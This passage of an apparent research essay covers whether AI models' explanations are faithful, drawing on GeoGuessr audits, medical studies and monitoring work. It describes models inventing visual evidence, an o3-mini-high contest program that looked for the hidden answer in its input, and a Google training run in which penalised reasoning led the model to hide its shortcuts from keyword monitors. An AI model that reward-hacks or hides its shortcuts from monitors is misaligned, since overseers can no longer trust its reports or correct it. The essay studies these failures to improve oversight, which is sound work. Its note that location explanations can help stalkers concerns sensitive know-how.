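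Jin and colleagues also say that GeoAgent's reasoning closely matches human reasoning. They support this with examples shown beside other models' explanations, but report no ratings from players and no count of invented details. The consistency score can't replace either check because the second model never sees the photograph. If GeoAgent invented a Cyrillic bus-stop sign, as Gemini did in GeoRC, the sign would raise GeoAgent's score whenever it led the second model to the right place.

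If a model that recognises Slovenia by its hills is trained on players' explanations, which often mention black-capped bollards, it may learn to cite the bollards while still relying on the hills. Its explanation would sound more expert, and might convince a champion, but it would be no more faithful to how the model identified the country.

Training might also lead a model to use the clues it writes about. Jin and colleagues masked poles, text, shops and foreground objects in some photographs, and GeoAgent still worked out the locations while citing other clues. They call this robustness, and it may be, but a model that recognised the place first and then looked for whatever evidence was left would behave the same way.

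*HoloGeo* (2026) describes a reward that is harder to earn with invented evidence. The model has to draw boxes around its clues in the image, and it gets a higher reward when its boxes match ones that annotators drew. It can't easily box a sign that doesn't exist, though it could still box a real bollard that played no part in its answer.

### Google's accidental penalty

Google's *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which the model's score depended on its written reasoning, because Google had accidentally applied its penalty for reward hacking to that reasoning as well. Reward hacking means getting a high score in a way the designers didn't intend, as when o3-mini-high wrote a contest program that looked for the hidden answer in the input.

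*Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes figures from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). During the run, words associated with hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while features of the solutions that suggest hacking became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% at the start to 36.4% by the end. Someone who monitored the run by searching the reasoning for suspicious words would have concluded that hacking was becoming less common.

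At the end of the run, the model still mentioned nearly two thirds of its shortcuts, so its reasoning still had some use. The run was also small and didn't contribute to any released model. But in a similar Google run where the reasoning was hidden from the scorer, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, so the penalty probably caused the drop.

OpenAI had warned of this in March 2025. *CoT Monitoring* reports that penalising suspicious reasoning improved models' behaviour under light training pressure, but under heavy pressure the models learned to hide their intentions and continued reward hacking. The paper suggests that developers may have to leave the reasoning alone and accept somewhat worse results to keep it useful for monitoring.

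Training on hobbyists' audits would differ from Google's accident because it would reward good reasons instead of penalising admissions. But in both cases, a model can often improve its score by changing only what it writes. If an auditor marked down o3-mini-high's open account of its trick and a developer trained on that mark, the resulting model might still use the trick but describe a respectable algorithm instead.

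### Audits held back for testing

The natural safeguard is to keep some audits out of training and use them only as tests. This works well for detecting memorisation, because a model that has memorised the champions' published reasoning chains will do well on those scenes and worse on new ones. GeoGuessr can supply almost unlimited new scenes, but someone still has to persuade champions to write about them.

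New scenes are a weaker test if the model has learned the champions' style. A model that has learned to mention bollards in Slovenia will also mention them in Slovenian scenes it has never seen, and the same champions will approve again. The held-back audit therefore needs a test that a model can't pass just by changing its style. An organiser could paint out the cited clue in one copy of a scene and an uncited patch of the same size in another, then compare how often each change alters the model's answer. If training raises the champions' marks but the cited clues affect the answer no more than before, the explanations have probably become more convincing without becoming more faithful.

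A held-back audit also becomes less reliable with repeated use. Suppose a developer has 20 versions of a model, all of which give flawed explanations 10% of the time, and auditors check 100 explanations from each. By luck alone, the best-looking version will typically have about five flaws. A developer who releases that version will think the error rate has halved, even though nobody trained on the audit. Auditing the chosen version on a fresh set of scenes would correct the mistake.

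Developers may also put pressure on a model's reasoning unintentionally, as Google did. *Monitoring Monitorability*, an OpenAI paper from December 2025, lists accidental and indirect pressure from other stages of training among the reasons written reasoning may become less informative. For example, if a developer rewards final answers for sounding like an expert's, the private reasoning might change too. Keeping the audit out of training doesn't prevent this, but it may help developers detect it.

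### From a game to medicine or law

Few people need an AI system to identify the country a road is in, so the champions' findings matter much more if they also apply to medical or legal advice. The models tested in GeoRC invented evidence and seemed to justify answers they had already reached, and either behavior could be dangerous in a hospital.

Similar findings in medicine are one reason to expect the habits to carry over. *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (2026) tested commercial models on medical exam questions by removing steps from their written reasoning. Only a small fraction of the steps were individually necessary for the answer, and removing a step improved accuracy more often than it reduced it. Planting a hint that pointed to a wrong answer reduced accuracy substantially. *Right Answer, Wrong Reason* (2026) used 150 questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam and reports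 that explanations of correct answers were often less faithful than explanations of wrong ones. This resembles the Ukrainian scene, where Gemini named the right country but cited letters that weren't there.

*Verbalising Model's Computation for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Detection* (2026) describes a detector that uses a model's internal activity to find unfaithful reasoning. After training on one set of questions, the detector kept 88–90% of its original performance when applied unchanged to others. This suggests that unfaithful reasoning has some features in common across question sets. However, the percentage overstates how well the detector transferred, because guessing scores 50% on balanced accuracy, one of the measures used. If the detector originally scored 75%, keeping 89% of that would give it a score of about 67%, a loss of a third of its advantage over guessing.

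Audit results may not carry over to other fields, because the same model can behave differently on different tasks. According to earlier research summarised in *Lie to Me* (2026), faithfulness depends on the combination of model, task and reasoning structure. *Faithful or Just Plausible?* reports results that differ from earlier ones in other fields, and warns that weaknesses may not generalise.

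In *cot monitoring still only breaks on simple tasks*, Dhoot gave 11 models questions with hints. The models often followed simple hints without acknowledging them, but hints that required calculation barely increased how often they gave the hinted answer. Monitoring may therefore fail mainly on simple tasks, because a model can use a simple hint without writing anything down but may need written steps to work through a complicated one. Dhoot also found that whether a model needs to write out its reasoning varies by model and task, so a safety argument that relies on reading the reasoning has to be made separately for each model.

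This suggests comparing kinds of task instead of whole fields. Recognising a country from a photograph and recognising a rash are both quick. A GeoGuessr audit may be a fair guide to how a model explains identifying a rash, but a poor one to how it explains a drug dose it had to calculate. Within law, spotting a familiar type of clause may be closer to GeoGuessr than working out how five clauses interact. This is a guess, but someone could test it.

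Training might carry over unevenly too. *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models* (2025) trained models to explain how they classified texts. When models had to name the words that mattered, training on one task made their explanations more faithful on others. For example, training on the sentiment of short messages raised the faithfulness score by 0.072 on a test of whether one sentence follows from another. When models had to remove the important words, or edit the text so that the answer changed, they struggled to explain unseen tasks faithfully. The format of an audit may therefore affect how much a model learns from it.

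Comparisons between fields are difficult partly because researchers define faithfulness differently. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) requires an explanation to identify every causally important factor in the model's decision and how those factors combined. *SIFT* (2026) argues that faithful legal reasoning should also follow precedent, and that faithful medical reasoning should follow the accepted standard of care. If a model ignored a leading case and then gave a complete and accurate account of its reasoning, that account would meet the first definition but not the second. The second definition is useful for deciding whether to trust legal advice, but it mixes how good the reasons are with whether the model used them.

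Results vary even with a single definition. *Reasoning in Two Dimensions* (2026) found no consistent relationship between faithfulness and correctness across its models and datasets, so the pattern in *Right Answer, Wrong Reason* may be specific to those medical questions. *Reasoning in Two Dimensions* did find that lower faithfulness correlated with greater uncertainty in every model and dataset, although the correlation ranged from 0.33 to 0.80.

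None of these studies ran the same models on photographs and on medical or legal questions. A direct test would rank models by how often they invent evidence in GeoGuessr scenes, then rank them again on medical images, with doctors as the auditors. If the tendency to invent evidence carries over between fields, the two rankings should be similar. With ten models, the correlation would have to be at least 0.63 to be significant at the 5% level, so the test would need many models or a strong effect.

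The doctors would be necessary because the auditors' knowledge doesn't carry over to medicine, even if the models' training does. In *Faithful or Just Plausible?*, physicians rated some models' explanations higher than others, while lay people rated them all about equally good. A GeoGuessr champion would be a lay person when reading a diagnosis, but could still contribute ways of checking it, such as asking where exactly in the image the evidence is.

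### Tasks with no answer key

A more basic difference between games and important work may be that game results are easier to verify. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) see a "growing chasm" between AI systems' performance on tasks with easily verified results and on open-ended tasks. As evidence of weak performance on open-ended tasks, they cite their own project, in which expert reviewers unambiguously rejected research papers written by leading AI agents. They expect capabilities to keep improving quickly and plan to repeat the test with newer models.

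Most of these hobbies deal with questions whose answers can be checked. This makes their audits easy to run and convincing, but it also makes them a biased sample of reasoning tasks. Developers can train a model on millions of photographs with known coordinates, or on programs with hidden tests, and automatically reward each correct answer, but they can't do this for advice on housing policy. A model may therefore reason well in a game and badly about housing, in which case a good result in the game would be falsely reassuring.

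A bad result is more informative than a good one. If a model invents evidence that anyone can check, such as a sign that isn't in the photograph, there is little reason to assume it will be more careful in fields where checking is harder. That is enough to justify an audit by people who know the other field, though it doesn't show how often the model would invent evidence there.

### Finding strangers from their photographs

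Better location explanations can also do harm. Jin and colleagues list criminal tracking and emergency response among the uses of their model, GeoAgent, but warn that such models can violate privacy or help criminals. They built GeoAgent by adapting a freely available model on eight graphics cards, so a stalker wouldn't necessarily have to rely on a large company that might refuse the request.

A stalker doesn't need an explanation to use a location, but an explanation makes a vague location more useful. GeoAgent places only about 16% of street scenes within 25 km, and even 25 km is too far away to find a person. If its explanation mentions a regional style of street lamp and a ridge to the east, someone with a map can continue the search. Explanations can also teach people, including those with bad intentions, to locate photographs themselves.

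The same explanations could help people hide where a photograph was taken. Someone posting a picture of their street could ask a model which details reveal the location, then crop or blur them. Hiding a location is harder than finding it, though, because one overlooked clue may be enough to identify it. In the test by Xu, Dong and colleagues, painting out one clue per photograph hardly affected o3's accuracy in identifying the country. GeoAgent also still worked when Jin and colleagues masked poles or text.

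The faithfulness of a model's explanation matters more to someone hiding their location than to a stalker. A stalker can check the model's guess against any true clue, even one the model never used. But someone who blurs a shop sign because the model cited it gains little if the model recognised the hills instead. It would be safer to run the edited picture through the model again before posting it, to see whether the model still finds the place.

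GeoAgent does poorly on indoor photos and scenes with few geographic clues, so for now street photos carry a greater risk of revealing someone's location than indoor photos do. Organisers of location audits can avoid adding to this risk by using Street View scenes, as GeoRC did, instead of asking volunteers to locate other people's holiday photos.
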